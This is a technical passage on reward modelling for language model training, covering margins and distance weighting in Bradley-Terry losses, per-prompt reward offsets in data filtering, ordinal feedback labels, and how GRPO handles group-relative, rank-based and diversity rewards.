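The reward-model loss has no β, but other features of training can change the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. Llama 2's developers asked judges how much better the chosen response was and subtracted a margin m, larger for stronger preferences, from the gap inside the loss, which becomes −log σ(gap − m). With a margin of 3, a gap of 4 gives the same loss as a gap of 1 without a margin. The gap is then no longer the log-odds of a preference, and a model trained on these scores with a KL penalty will move further on pairs where judges called the chosen response "much better".

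In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared this with multiplying the ordinary loss by m. A multiplier changes how much a pair counts, while a margin changes the gap that training aims for. They had helpfulness ratings and preferences for the same responses, so they also trained a model to predict the ratings directly. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. Accuracy was 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and the margin, 92.7% for the multiplier and 93.0% for the ratings model. Training the ratings model further on preferences, with the multiplier, raised this to 93.7%. RewardBench checks only the order within each pair, so these figures do not show which method has the best gaps. According to Lambert, the developers of Llama 3 dropped the margin because it had stopped helping much.

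A less visible influence comes from the features themselves. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out how strongly each pair changes the network. For the final weights w, the size of the update is proportional to

(1 − σ(gap)) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, which also appears in the Elo update. The second is the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form for the rest of the network.

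Suppose the reward model puts the wrong response ahead by 1 in a pair at distance 1, and the right response ahead by 1 in a pair at distance 10. The updates are in the ratio 0.73 to 2.69, so the pair already in the right order changes the weights more. An ordinary table of scores does not have this problem, because its logistic regression gives each item its own column. Every two items are then equally far apart, and only the prediction error varies.

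Distance has an even stronger effect on the gap between the two responses, because an update to w changes that gap in proportion to the square of the distance. A pair ten times closer therefore takes about a hundred times as many equal steps to separate. Responses that differ by one wrong line of code are often close together in this sense, while a refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request are usually far apart. On RewardBench, pairs that test reasoning had the smallest distances and the weakest updates on average.

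Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its distance and multiplies the result by a running average of the distances. They tested it with two small language models and two training sets of 80,000 pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points across the four combinations of model and training set. Most of this came from reasoning, which improved by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on chat and safety fell slightly in one of the four combinations. In best-of-n selection with up to 402 responses, selecting with NormBT also produced responses that a larger reward model scored higher.

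If the Bradley-Terry model were true, weighting the pairs differently would not change the final rewards given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, because each pair's expected loss is lowest at its true log-odds whatever its weight. Real training stops long before the rewards reach those values, often after one pass through the data, so pairs that are close together may end up with smaller reward gaps than the judges' choices warrant. If this halved the gaps on coding prompts, a developer training under a KL penalty would in effect apply twice the penalty to code. The error would not show up in RewardBench or best-of-n selection as long as the responses were ranked correctly.

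## Whether reward scores can be compared across prompts

Best-of-n selection and training with a KL penalty both compare responses to the same prompt, so it does no harm if a reward model scores everything higher on one prompt than on another. Developers also use rewards to compare responses to different prompts, for example when they keep the highest-scoring tenth of a large dataset for further training. This works only if a reward of 3 means about the same quality for a poem as for a tax answer.

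Ordinary preference data do not make reward scores comparable across prompts. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe a reward model as a single network that stands in for many Bradley-Terry models, one for each prompt. Each prompt is a separate comparison group, so adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the rewards leaves the loss unchanged. A dataset with 50,000 prompts therefore has 50,000 offsets that the loss does not determine.

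### What an offset can change

Suppose a reward model scores three poems and three answers to tax questions, and a developer keeps the three responses with the highest rewards. People have also rated all six from 0 to 4. The last two columns show the result of adding 2 to the reward of every tax answer.

| Response | Human rating | Reward | Kept? | Shifted reward | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
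| Poem A | 4 | 3.0 | Yes | 3.0 | Yes |
| Poem B | 3 | 2.0 | Yes | 2.0 | No |
| Poem C | 1 | 1.0 | No | 1.0 | No |
| Tax answer D | 3 | 2.5 | Yes | 4.5 | Yes |
| Tax answer E | 1 | 1.5 | No | 3.5 | Yes |
| Tax answer F | 0 | 0.5 | No | 2.5 | No |

The poems still rank A, B, C and the tax answers D, E, F, so a benchmark that compares responses to the same prompt would score both sets of rewards the same. But the shift replaces poem B with tax answer E among the kept responses, and their average rating falls from 3.33 to 2.67. A fixed quality threshold does even worse. A threshold of 2.2 accepts A and D before the shift, but afterwards it accepts A and all three tax answers, including the one that people rated 0.

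*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) sorts the uses of a reward model by whether a prompt's offset can affect them. The table below adds a few cases.

| Use of the rewards | Effect of a prompt's offset |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of n responses to one prompt | None |
| Picking a better and a worse response to one prompt for DPO | None |
| Comparing two language models on the same prompts | None |
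| Comparing language models on different prompts | Can change the ranking |
| Keeping the top 30% of responses to many prompts | Can change the kept set |
| Accepting every response above a fixed reward | Can change what passes |

In practice, a reward threshold set on one dataset can keep a very different share of responses on another. For five of six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to one half of a set of prompts kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but 46% to 60% of those in a different dataset. The responses in that dataset came from other language models and may have been better, so the offsets may not be the cause. A developer can't tell which explanation is right from the rewards alone.

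### Training with and without prompt averages

Poolwise tests how well a reward model filters data. It starts with a pool of responses to many prompts, where each response has a quality rating from a source other than the reward model. The tester keeps a fixed share of the pool, usually the 30% with the highest rewards, and reports the average rating of the responses kept. Keeping responses at random gives a baseline, and keeping those with the highest ratings gives an upper limit. The tester also reports pair accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher reward to the better of two responses to the same prompt.

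Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this test to find out whether it helps to teach a reward model the average quality of each prompt's responses. They worked with HelpSteer, a dataset in which one person rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Suppose a prompt has n responses with rewards rⱼ and ratings hⱼ, and write eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ for the errors. The average squared error splits into two parts:

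(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²,

where a bar means the average over the prompt's responses. The first part measures errors in the gaps between responses, and the second measures the error in their overall level. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and the model gives them rewards of 1 and −1, the gap is exactly right and the first part is zero. The level is 3 too low, so the second part is 9.

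They trained three versions of each model, identical except for the second part of the loss. The correct-mean version used the full loss. The permuted-mean version replaced h̄ with another prompt's average rating, so the model still had a target for the level, but an uninformative one. The omitted-mean version dropped the second part, which leaves every prompt's offset free, as Bradley-Terry training does.

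The training data were 5,239 prompts with four responses each. The test used 1,123 other prompts, and the figures are averages over five training runs:

| Model size and version | Average rating of kept responses | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, correct means | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| 1.7 billion, permuted means | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| 1.7 billion, omitted means | 3.226 | 0.761 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, correct means | 3.297 | 0.734 |
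| 0.6 billion, permuted means | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| 0.6 billion, omitted means | 3.202 | 0.742 |

Random selection gives 2.850, and the upper limit is 3.808. For the larger model, the correct-mean version scored 0.118 points higher than the omitted-mean version, with an interval of 0.072 to 0.160, and it scored higher in all five pairs of runs. The omitted-mean version is 0.376 points better than random selection, so knowing the prompt averages increases the benefit of filtering by almost a third.

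The omitted-mean version had the highest pair accuracy at both sizes. A developer who chose by pair accuracy, as most benchmarks encourage, would pick the wrong model for filtering.

A further experiment compared the correct-mean version with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, using 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, and testing the models on 378 HelpSteer prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses that the correct-mean version kept were rated 0.180 higher on average than those a Bradley-Terry model kept. When the models picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference was only 0.016, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from comparing responses across prompts.

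The prompt averages don't explain the whole 0.180, though. The omitted-mean version, which also leaves the offsets free, was only 0.060 behind the correct-mean version and 0.120 ahead of Bradley-Terry. One possible reason is that the squared-error loss stops widening the score gap between two responses once it matches the gap in their ratings, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss for a single judgment always falls as the score gap widens. Under Bradley-Terry, some prompts may therefore end up with much larger gaps than others, and the winners on those prompts would be overrepresented at the top of the pool.

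### Taking the offsets out

If the offsets are arbitrary, removing them should do no harm. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on six published reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had two small language models write twelve new responses to each of the 378 prompts, estimated each prompt's offset as the average reward of those twelve responses, and subtracted it from the rewards of the four original responses. This subtraction leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged.

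Filtering got worse for all six models:

| Reward model | Trained on | Share of kept set replaced | Rating of responses dropped | Rating of responses added | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | Pairs | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 | Pairs | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.264 |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.148 |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.150 |
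| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.128 |
| DPA | Ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.066 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the ratings in the two columns before it. For the first model, the change removes about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. The two models that lost the most were trained on pairs, with a loss function that does not constrain the offsets.

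The result also holds beyond helpfulness ratings. On a test of whether responses follow precise instructions, subtracting the reference average lowered the share of kept responses that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, scored by how much of the important content they include, five of the six models did worse and ArmoRM's result barely changed. Two Claude models that rated the HelpSteer responses directly, without any reward-model training, also selected worse responses after the subtraction, by 0.098 and 0.215 points.

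### Why a free offset can still be informative

The loss doesn't determine the offsets, but training a network still affects them because the same weights score every response to every prompt. In a table with a separate score for every response, each prompt's average would stay at its initial value. Suppose that training on many prompts teaches a network to give a lower reward to an answer with a factual error than to one without. The network would then give low rewards to all the responses to a hard question that every response gets wrong, even though no judge compared them with the answers to an easier question.

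Shared features link the prompts here in the same way that spelling mistakes linked the two groups of essays earlier, and under the same conditions. A network with different offsets c(x) would fit the comparisons equally well, so the useful offsets come from the network's design and training.

A model's average reward for a prompt can partly reflect how highly people rate the responses, but this depends on the dataset. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between average reward and average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58, partly because both averages used the same responses. When the rewards came from one half of each prompt's responses and the ratings from the other half, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves had a correlation of only 0.38, so the models achieved a good part of the correlation that was possible. On a set of Reddit posts, the same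 split-half calculation gave 0.00 to 0.09 for the models and 0.54 for people's votes.

The offset a reward model adds to every response to a prompt can be largely unrelated to quality. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, human ratings of two responses to the same prompt are no more alike than ratings of responses to different prompts, yet differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' rewards. Prompt length may be part of the reason. Every published reward model tested gave lower average rewards to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings hardly differed.

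So the subtraction experiment shows only that the offsets contained more useful information than noise for these pools, not that they are right. Subtracting the reference average also makes the reward measure how much better a response is than what a small language model would write for the same prompt. This penalizes excellent answers to easy questions, which small models also answer well. After the subtraction, the filter kept fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses and more from the third with the worst-rated.

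Ideal offsets would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points by changing how many responses were kept from each prompt, without changing any ranking within a prompt. Correcting the rankings as well would have added at most 0.055 points. These figures overstate what is achievable, because each rating is one person's opinion and the ideal choice is fitted to the noise in those ratings. Still, they suggest that errors in comparing prompts lower the average rating much more than errors in ranking responses to the same prompt.

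Nobody has yet found a reliable way to make that improvement to an existing reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference average, but when they chose the fraction on half the prompts, the best value was almost always zero. Fitting a formula to predict ratings from the reward and the reference average changed the result on new prompts by −0.011 to +0.018 points.

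It is also unclear how much a language model gains from training on better-filtered data. One model was fine-tuned on pairs filtered by the original rewards and another on pairs filtered by the adjusted rewards. The two filtered sets had little overlap, but neither model was clearly better. Both won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, so the training had too little effect for the test to show much about the filtering methods.

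### Asking judges to compare across prompts

Sun and colleagues propose collecting the missing cross-prompt comparisons by showing annotators two responses to different prompts. They argue that this also makes the labels more accurate, because annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. A language model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, whereas its responses to different prompts differ both in how well the model did and in how hard the prompt was.

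Labels from comparing responses to different prompts are provably at least as accurate, on average, as labels from comparing responses to the same prompt, under two assumptions. First, the true rewards for each prompt must follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution that differs between prompts only in its centre and spread. Second, a judge's chance of being right must depend only on the size of the gap between the two responses' true rewards, rising quickly at first and then more slowly as the gap grows.

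For example, suppose true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. They label about 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average reward also varies across prompts, with a variance of 3, they label about 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

Higher accuracy doesn't always mean more information, because comparisons that one answer almost always wins are little help in estimating the size of the gap. The additional correct labels in the example also come from differences between prompts, so they help to estimate the offsets but don't directly help to choose between two answers to the same question.

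In experiments with 40,000 pairs, labels comparing responses to different prompts improved best-of-500 selection, even though that selection depends only on the ranking within a prompt. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar. Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and ranked them by quality. When the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle responses, training on them often produced a useless reward model, and cross-prompt pairs worked much better. When the pairs consisted of the best and worst responses, cross-prompt pairs offered little or no advantage. Randomly chosen pairs had quality gaps about as small as those of the middle pairs, so the problem is probably common in practice.

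These results are limited evidence about offsets, because existing reward models again supplied the labels. Such a model can rank any two responses by comparing their rewards, but if it was trained only on same-prompt pairs, its ranking across prompts depends on the offsets in question. Best-of-n selection also can't show whether the new model's offsets are good. The experiments show that consistent cross-prompt labels can improve rankings within a prompt, but not whether people could provide such labels.

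People can judge which of two responses to different prompts better does what the user asked, but their judgments can be biased. A judge who finds poetry more impressive than tax advice will tend to favour the poems, and a judge who knows nothing about tax can't tell which tax answers are wrong. Any such bias also biases the estimated offsets between prompts, as it does when examiners compare scripts from different years.

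Cross-prompt judgments are probably noisier too, which would violate the assumption that accuracy depends only on the true gap. In the example above, if judges were half as sensitive to differences across prompts, their accuracy would fall from 77.8% back to 67.5%, eliminating the advantage. One compromise is to compare responses only across closely related prompts, where judges can apply the same criteria.

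### Labels with a fixed meaning

Another approach replaces comparisons with labels that mean the same thing on every prompt. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) take such labels from users' replies to a chatbot. They started from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations, and used a language model to classify each user's next message by what it implied about the previous response. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To find more positive examples, they also counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction.

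This produced 186,000 responses, labeled 1 for explicit rejection, 2 for correction of an error, 3 for positive engagement or 4 for explicit satisfaction. For each response, the reward model estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is the expected label, which is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. This method, called ordinal regression, doesn't assume that the four levels are equally far apart. Its loss, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, changes if all of a prompt's rewards rise by the same amount, so the labels determine each prompt's offset.

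Peng and colleagues tested their model on 948 other responses from WildChat, measuring how often a response that satisfied its user scored higher than one that didn't, across all prompts. Their model did much better than several reward models trained on pairs. However, the test labels came from the same classification procedure as its training labels, and the other models weren't trained on such labels. Part of the difference may therefore come from learning how users reply rather than from scoring quality more accurately.

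The independent Poolwise test is less favourable to WildReward. When WildReward was used to filter HelpSteer, the responses it kept had an average rating of 3.24, while those kept by the six other reward models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33. Labels with a fixed meaning gave WildReward no visible advantage in this filtering task.

Users' reactions are also biased. People often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even if the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels with this bias, about 0.3% of the data. The smaller of their two models preferred a proper refusal on sensitive prompts 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. A fixed scale makes the offsets depend on the labels, so a consistent error in the labels for one kind of prompt causes an error in the offset for that kind.

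*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines preferences with coarser absolute labels, in which people mark some responses as good, normal or bad. Its model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and training pushes the probability into the part of the scale that matches the label. The aim is a reward with a reliable threshold for accepting responses, which the paper argues Bradley-Terry scores cannot provide. Adding the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. But those benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't test whether a threshold works equally well across prompts.

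### Fixing the level with a penalty

A developer can also make the level definite without collecting any new labels. Hong and colleagues add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss equal to a small constant λ times

(average reward of all responses in the batch)²,

where a batch is the set of comparisons that the network processes in one training step. They call this batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. Its purpose is to stop extreme rewards and make the model more reliable on unfamiliar data, but it may look like a solution to the offset problem.

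A penalty on the average reward in a batch does not make scores comparable across prompts, because it constrains only the overall level of the batch. Suppose a batch contains two prompts, one with rewards of 11 and 9 and the other with rewards of −9 and −11. The batch average is zero, so the penalty is zero, although the two prompts' average rewards are 20 points apart.

Over many random batches it does have a slight effect on individual prompts. If each batch contains B prompts, the average penalty is roughly

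λ (μ² + V/B),

where μ is the overall average reward and V is the variance of the prompts' averages. The second term pulls all the prompts towards the same average, though with 100 prompts in a batch the pull is only a hundredth as strong as the pull on the overall level. A stronger pull would not necessarily be an improvement, because it amounts to assuming that every prompt's responses are equally good.

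The reported benefits are for comparisons within a prompt. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs with subtle differences, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

Some losses fix every prompt's offset. One that Hong and colleagues tested for comparison adds −log σ(r) for the chosen response and −log σ(−r) for the rejected one. This pushes the chosen response's score above zero and the rejected one's below it, so each pair is centred near zero, whether both responses are good or both are terrible. Reward models trained with this loss were consistently less accurate than those trained with plain Bradley-Terry.

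The Poolwise experiments included a similar case, in which the model learned to predict 1 for every chosen response and 0 for every rejected one. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses it kept had an average rating of 3.054, almost the same as Bradley-Terry's 3.042 and well below the correct-mean version's 3.222. Simple targets like these are enough to determine the offsets, but filtering improves only if the targets reflect how good each prompt's responses are.

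### Separating the prompt from the response

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, divide the reward gap between two responses into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part depends only on the responses, and may favor the longer one, for example. The prompt-related part is what the prompt adds. Ordinary training can widen the gap through the prompt-free part alone, producing a model that scores long answers higher even when the user asked for a short one. Their method prioritizes training pairs with a small prompt-free gap. They tested it on data in which the longer response was chosen in 80% of pairs, and report that it reduces this kind of bias.

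Changing the balance between the two parts addresses a different problem. It doesn't put scores for different prompts on one scale, because a prompt's offset cancels out of the gap before the gap is divided.

The distinction does help locate the useful information in the offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored the HelpSteer responses after replacing every prompt with a single fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." The rewards still varied a great deal from one original prompt to another, presumably because responses to the same prompt share a subject and a style. But the correlation between the average rewards and the average human ratings, which had been between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Some of the fall may have occurred because the models scored less reliably with an unfamiliar instruction. Apart from that, the useful part of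 an offset comes from how well the responses suit their prompt, and a filter based only on the responses would lose it.

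## Rewards computed from a ranking within one group of responses

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, trains a language model by comparing each response only with others to the same prompt. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model writes K responses, and a reward model or an automatic test scores them. The advantage of response *i* is its reward minus the group's average reward,

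Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Four poems with rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1 have advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Adding 5 to every reward also adds 5 to the average, so the advantages stay the same. A prompt's offset therefore has no effect on training, even when it contains information that would help filter data. *DeepSeekMath* notes that computing advantages relative to the group suits reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

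Subtracting the average makes training less noisy. With raw rewards of 103, 102, 102 and 101, each step would push all four poems up strongly, and the differences between them would emerge only over many samples. The subtraction doesn't change the average direction of training, because probabilities always sum to 1:

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0.

An amount that doesn't depend on the response therefore contributes nothing on average. Older methods estimate a suitable amount with a second network, often about as large as the model being trained, which GRPO doesn't need. The group's average includes the response's own reward, but this only shrinks each advantage to (K − 1)/K times the difference between that reward and the average reward of the other responses.

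### Dividing by the standard deviation

In its original form, GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 then changes nothing either, so the scale cancels along with the offset. With two responses, only the order is left, as Vojnovic and Yun show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025):

| Two rewards | Bradley-Terry preference for the first | Advantages before division | Advantages after division |
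|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 99.3% | 2.5, −2.5 | 1, −1 |
| 0.1 and 0 | 52.5% | 0.05, −0.05 | 1, −1 |
| 2 and 2 | 50% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With two responses, a trivial difference in reward counts as much as a large one, while identical rewards give no signal. With three or more, normalization preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, but not their overall scale. Rewards of 5, 0.1 and 0 become about 1.41, −0.69 and −0.73, and so do rewards of 0.05, 0.001 and 0.

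Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training optimises. Vojnovic and Yun prove that with groups of two, GRPO favours responses that are likely to get a higher reward than another response from the current model. This likelihood is a Borda score, which depends only on the order of the rewards. In very large groups, GRPO favours a high average reward measured in units of the prompt's standard deviation. If a reward model arbitrarily doubles the gaps between rewards on one prompt and halves them on another, the division corrects this, but it also erases real differences between prompts in how much the choice of response matters.

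*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that dividing by the standard deviation gives questions unequal weights. The effect is mild when a test returns only 0 or 1. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four responses pass and 0.33 if only one does, so the second group gets about 1.5 times as much weight. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, show that the effect can be much larger with fractional rewards. They train models to recommend films that people suggested in reply to a request. As a worst case, suppose the reward is the share of people who named a film, and only one of the eight responses names a film that anyone suggested. That response gets the same advantage whether one person in forty named the film or all forty did. Training on such fractional rewards diverged for one model, but it worked about as well as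 training on 0/1 rewards for another model with the length of its lists controlled.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) summarizes two variants that change this step: Dr. GRPO drops the division, and DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal.

### Ranks and win rates as rewards

Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with reward models that gave similar images nearly identical scores. The scores kept rising during training while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in trip-planning agents. As the agent improves, a judge's scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9, and they vary about as much between repeated scorings of one plan as between different plans.

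The division does harm by giving a group whose order is mostly noise as much influence as a group with clear differences. It doesn't make the order within a group less reliable, because it enlarges real differences and noise by the same factor.

Both papers compare responses within the group instead of scoring each one separately. Wang and colleagues compare every pair of images and reward each image with its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. Zhang and colleagues run a tournament and convert the final ranks into equally spaced rewards, such as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for five responses. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same conversion.

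Ranking gives every group the same set of rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation changes only the overall size of the training steps. But five almost identical plans still get rewards from 1 down to 0, so ranking reduces the noise only if direct comparisons are more reliable than separate scores.

Results for trip planning suggest that rewards based on ranks might work better than separate scores. Agents trained on tournament ranks beat reference answers 41.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% for agents trained using GRPO with separate scores. However, the tournament's judge also read the agent's reasoning and use of tools, while the judge in the GRPO runs saw only final answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

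Zhang and colleagues also compared tournament formats with eight plans per group. Comparing all 28 pairs led to a win rate of 32.9%. A knockout seeded by comparing each plan with one reference plan needed 14 comparisons and reached 32.5%. A Swiss-system tournament, in which plans with similar records meet in each round, reached 28.3%.

### Bradley-Terry scores for software agents

A win rate can mislead when opponents differ in strength, and a Bradley-Terry fit corrects for this. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fit the model within each group to train agents that repair software bugs. An agent makes eight attempts at each bug, and a test suite gives each attempt 1 for passing or 0 for failing. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, even if some attempts found the right file and others achieved nothing.

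The method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, first separates the attempts that passed from those that failed. The model that made the attempts then acts as the judge and compares attempts with the same outcome. It is given the correct repair, which the agent never sees, and a summary of each attempt's actions. For failed attempts, it decides which made more useful progress and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong.

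The judge compares every pair when there are up to four attempts. For larger groups, it follows a Swiss-style schedule, in which each round preferably pairs attempts that have similar numbers of wins and have not yet been compared with each other. Eight attempts take five rounds of four comparisons, which cover 20 of the 28 possible pairs.

Wu and colleagues then choose scores that maximize

Σ m log σ(u_winner − u_loser) − (λ/2) Σ uᵢ²,

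where m is 1, 2 or 3 for a slight, clear or strong preference. A strong preference thus counts as three identical wins. The second term is the ridge penalty, and the fitting procedure also subtracts the average score after every pass.

Several further steps turn the scores into rewards. The method standardizes them, giving each attempt a value z, and computes

sign(z) × tanh(max(|z| − 0.5, 0)/0.5).

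This sets values within half a standard deviation of the average to zero and compresses large ones. The method then centres the values outside this "deadzone", rescales them so that the largest has size 1, and multiplies them by 0.15. Here is an example with four failed attempts:

| Attempt | Fitted score | Standardized | After deadzone and tanh | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.37 | 0.94 | 0.150 |
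| B | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.6 | −0.55 | −0.09 | −0.025 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.91 | −0.68 | −0.125 |

This procedure discards the Bradley-Terry scale, so doubling every fitted score would leave the rewards unchanged. With only two failed attempts, the rewards are always 0.15 and −0.15, whether the judge's preference was slight or strong. If one of eight attempts scores far above the other seven, which are tied, it is the only one outside the deadzone, and centring sets its reward to zero despite its high score.

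In the main version, passing attempts keep a reward of 1 and only failed attempts get these extra rewards, so a failure can't score above a pass. Wu and colleagues compute each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from its own. When all eight attempts fail, the best one's advantage is at most about 0.17, compared with 1 for a single pass among seven failures. They don't divide by the standard deviation, which would have removed this limit.

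The table gives the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Model and training steps | Test results only | With within-group rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| 14 billion parameters, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| 32 billion parameters, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

The gains are modest, and the standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points measure variation across repeated evaluations, not across repeated training runs. With random rewards of the same size, the smaller model scored 30.9% after 270 steps, so the ranking itself seems to matter. Judging added about 20% to training time, but longer training doesn't explain the gain, since 270 steps with the extra rewards gave better results than 400 without them.

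The Bradley-Terry fit's contribution is less clear, because Wu and colleagues don't compare it with simple win counts. Some of the gain may also come from showing the judge the correct repair, which training on test results alone doesn't use.

### Why a constant total matters

Each comparison produces one win, so when every pair among K responses is compared, their win rates add up to K/2. Equally spaced rank rewards have the same total. If every response gets better by the same amount, the average reward is still one half, so a developer has to measure progress against fixed reference answers.

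Subtracting the average reward of the other responses is harmless only if that average doesn't depend on the response being scored. Win rates break this assumption because they also depend on the other responses in the group. When a response wins a comparison, it lowers another response's reward and therefore the average of the others.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what GRPO does with such rewards when it subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let O(y) be the reward that response y can expect for itself, and let E(y) be the total that the other K − 1 responses can expect when y is in the group. Up to an overall factor, GRPO's average update is the same as if each response had the reward

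O(y) − E(y)/(K − 1).

To raise the group's average reward, training should instead use O(y) + E(y). GRPO therefore weights a response's effect on the others by −1/(K − 1) instead of +1. With an ordinary reward, E(y) is the same for every response, so this weight makes no difference.

For win rates, O(y) + E(y) always equals K/2. Substituting E(y) = K/2 − O(y) gives

O(y) − E(y)/(K − 1) = [K/(K − 1)] O(y) − a constant.

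GRPO thus pushes the model towards responses with high win rates and multiplies that push by K/(K − 1), which is 2 for groups of two and 1.14 for groups of eight. When the win rate is the only reward, the factor changes only the step size. Gao and colleagues class this case as harmless.

O(y) is the chance that response y beats another response from the current model, so the model can improve in this way even though the group's average reward never changes. If the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score also has the highest win rate, whatever else the model writes. If the preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, a model that mostly writes rock would learn to write paper, then scissors, then rock again.

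### Team-GRPO and diversity rewards

Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which gives the effect on other responses its full weight of +1. Let R be the total reward of a group. The advantage of response k is

Aₖ = R(whole group) − [K/(K − 1)] R(group without k),

where the second term recomputes the rewards as if k had never been there. This equals K times the change that k makes to the average reward.

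They designed it mainly for rewards that encourage varied answers. Suppose a bonus depends on how different two responses are. In a group of two, both get the same bonus, so subtracting the average removes it. In larger groups, GRPO keeps some of the bonus, but always at less than half its proper weight.

In one test, a model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country and was rewarded for matching that country's spread of opinion. With two responses per question, GRPO converged on the majority answer and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08.

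These failures don't carry over to preference rankings. The table shows how much weight each kind of reward gets in the average update, relative to an ordinary reward:

| Reward | GRPO, two responses | GRPO, eight responses | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Win rate within the group | 2 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Pairwise diversity bonus | 0 | 0.86 | 2 |

Team-GRPO would be the wrong choice for training on win rates alone. In a group of K responses, with K at least three, the win rates sum to K/2, and to (K − 1)/2 when any one response is removed, so every advantage is exactly zero.

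The extra rewards for software agents also have a constant total, which is zero in every group. With eight attempts, subtracting the average of the other attempts gives these rewards 1.14 times their nominal weight relative to the test results, a small distortion. Team-GRPO would remove the extra rewards and train the agent on the test results alone.

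## Judges who use different scales

A fitted score gap describes a panel of judges taken together. Within the panel, one judge may pick the better response nine times in ten and another only six times in ten. A model can allow for this by giving each judge k a scale gₖ:

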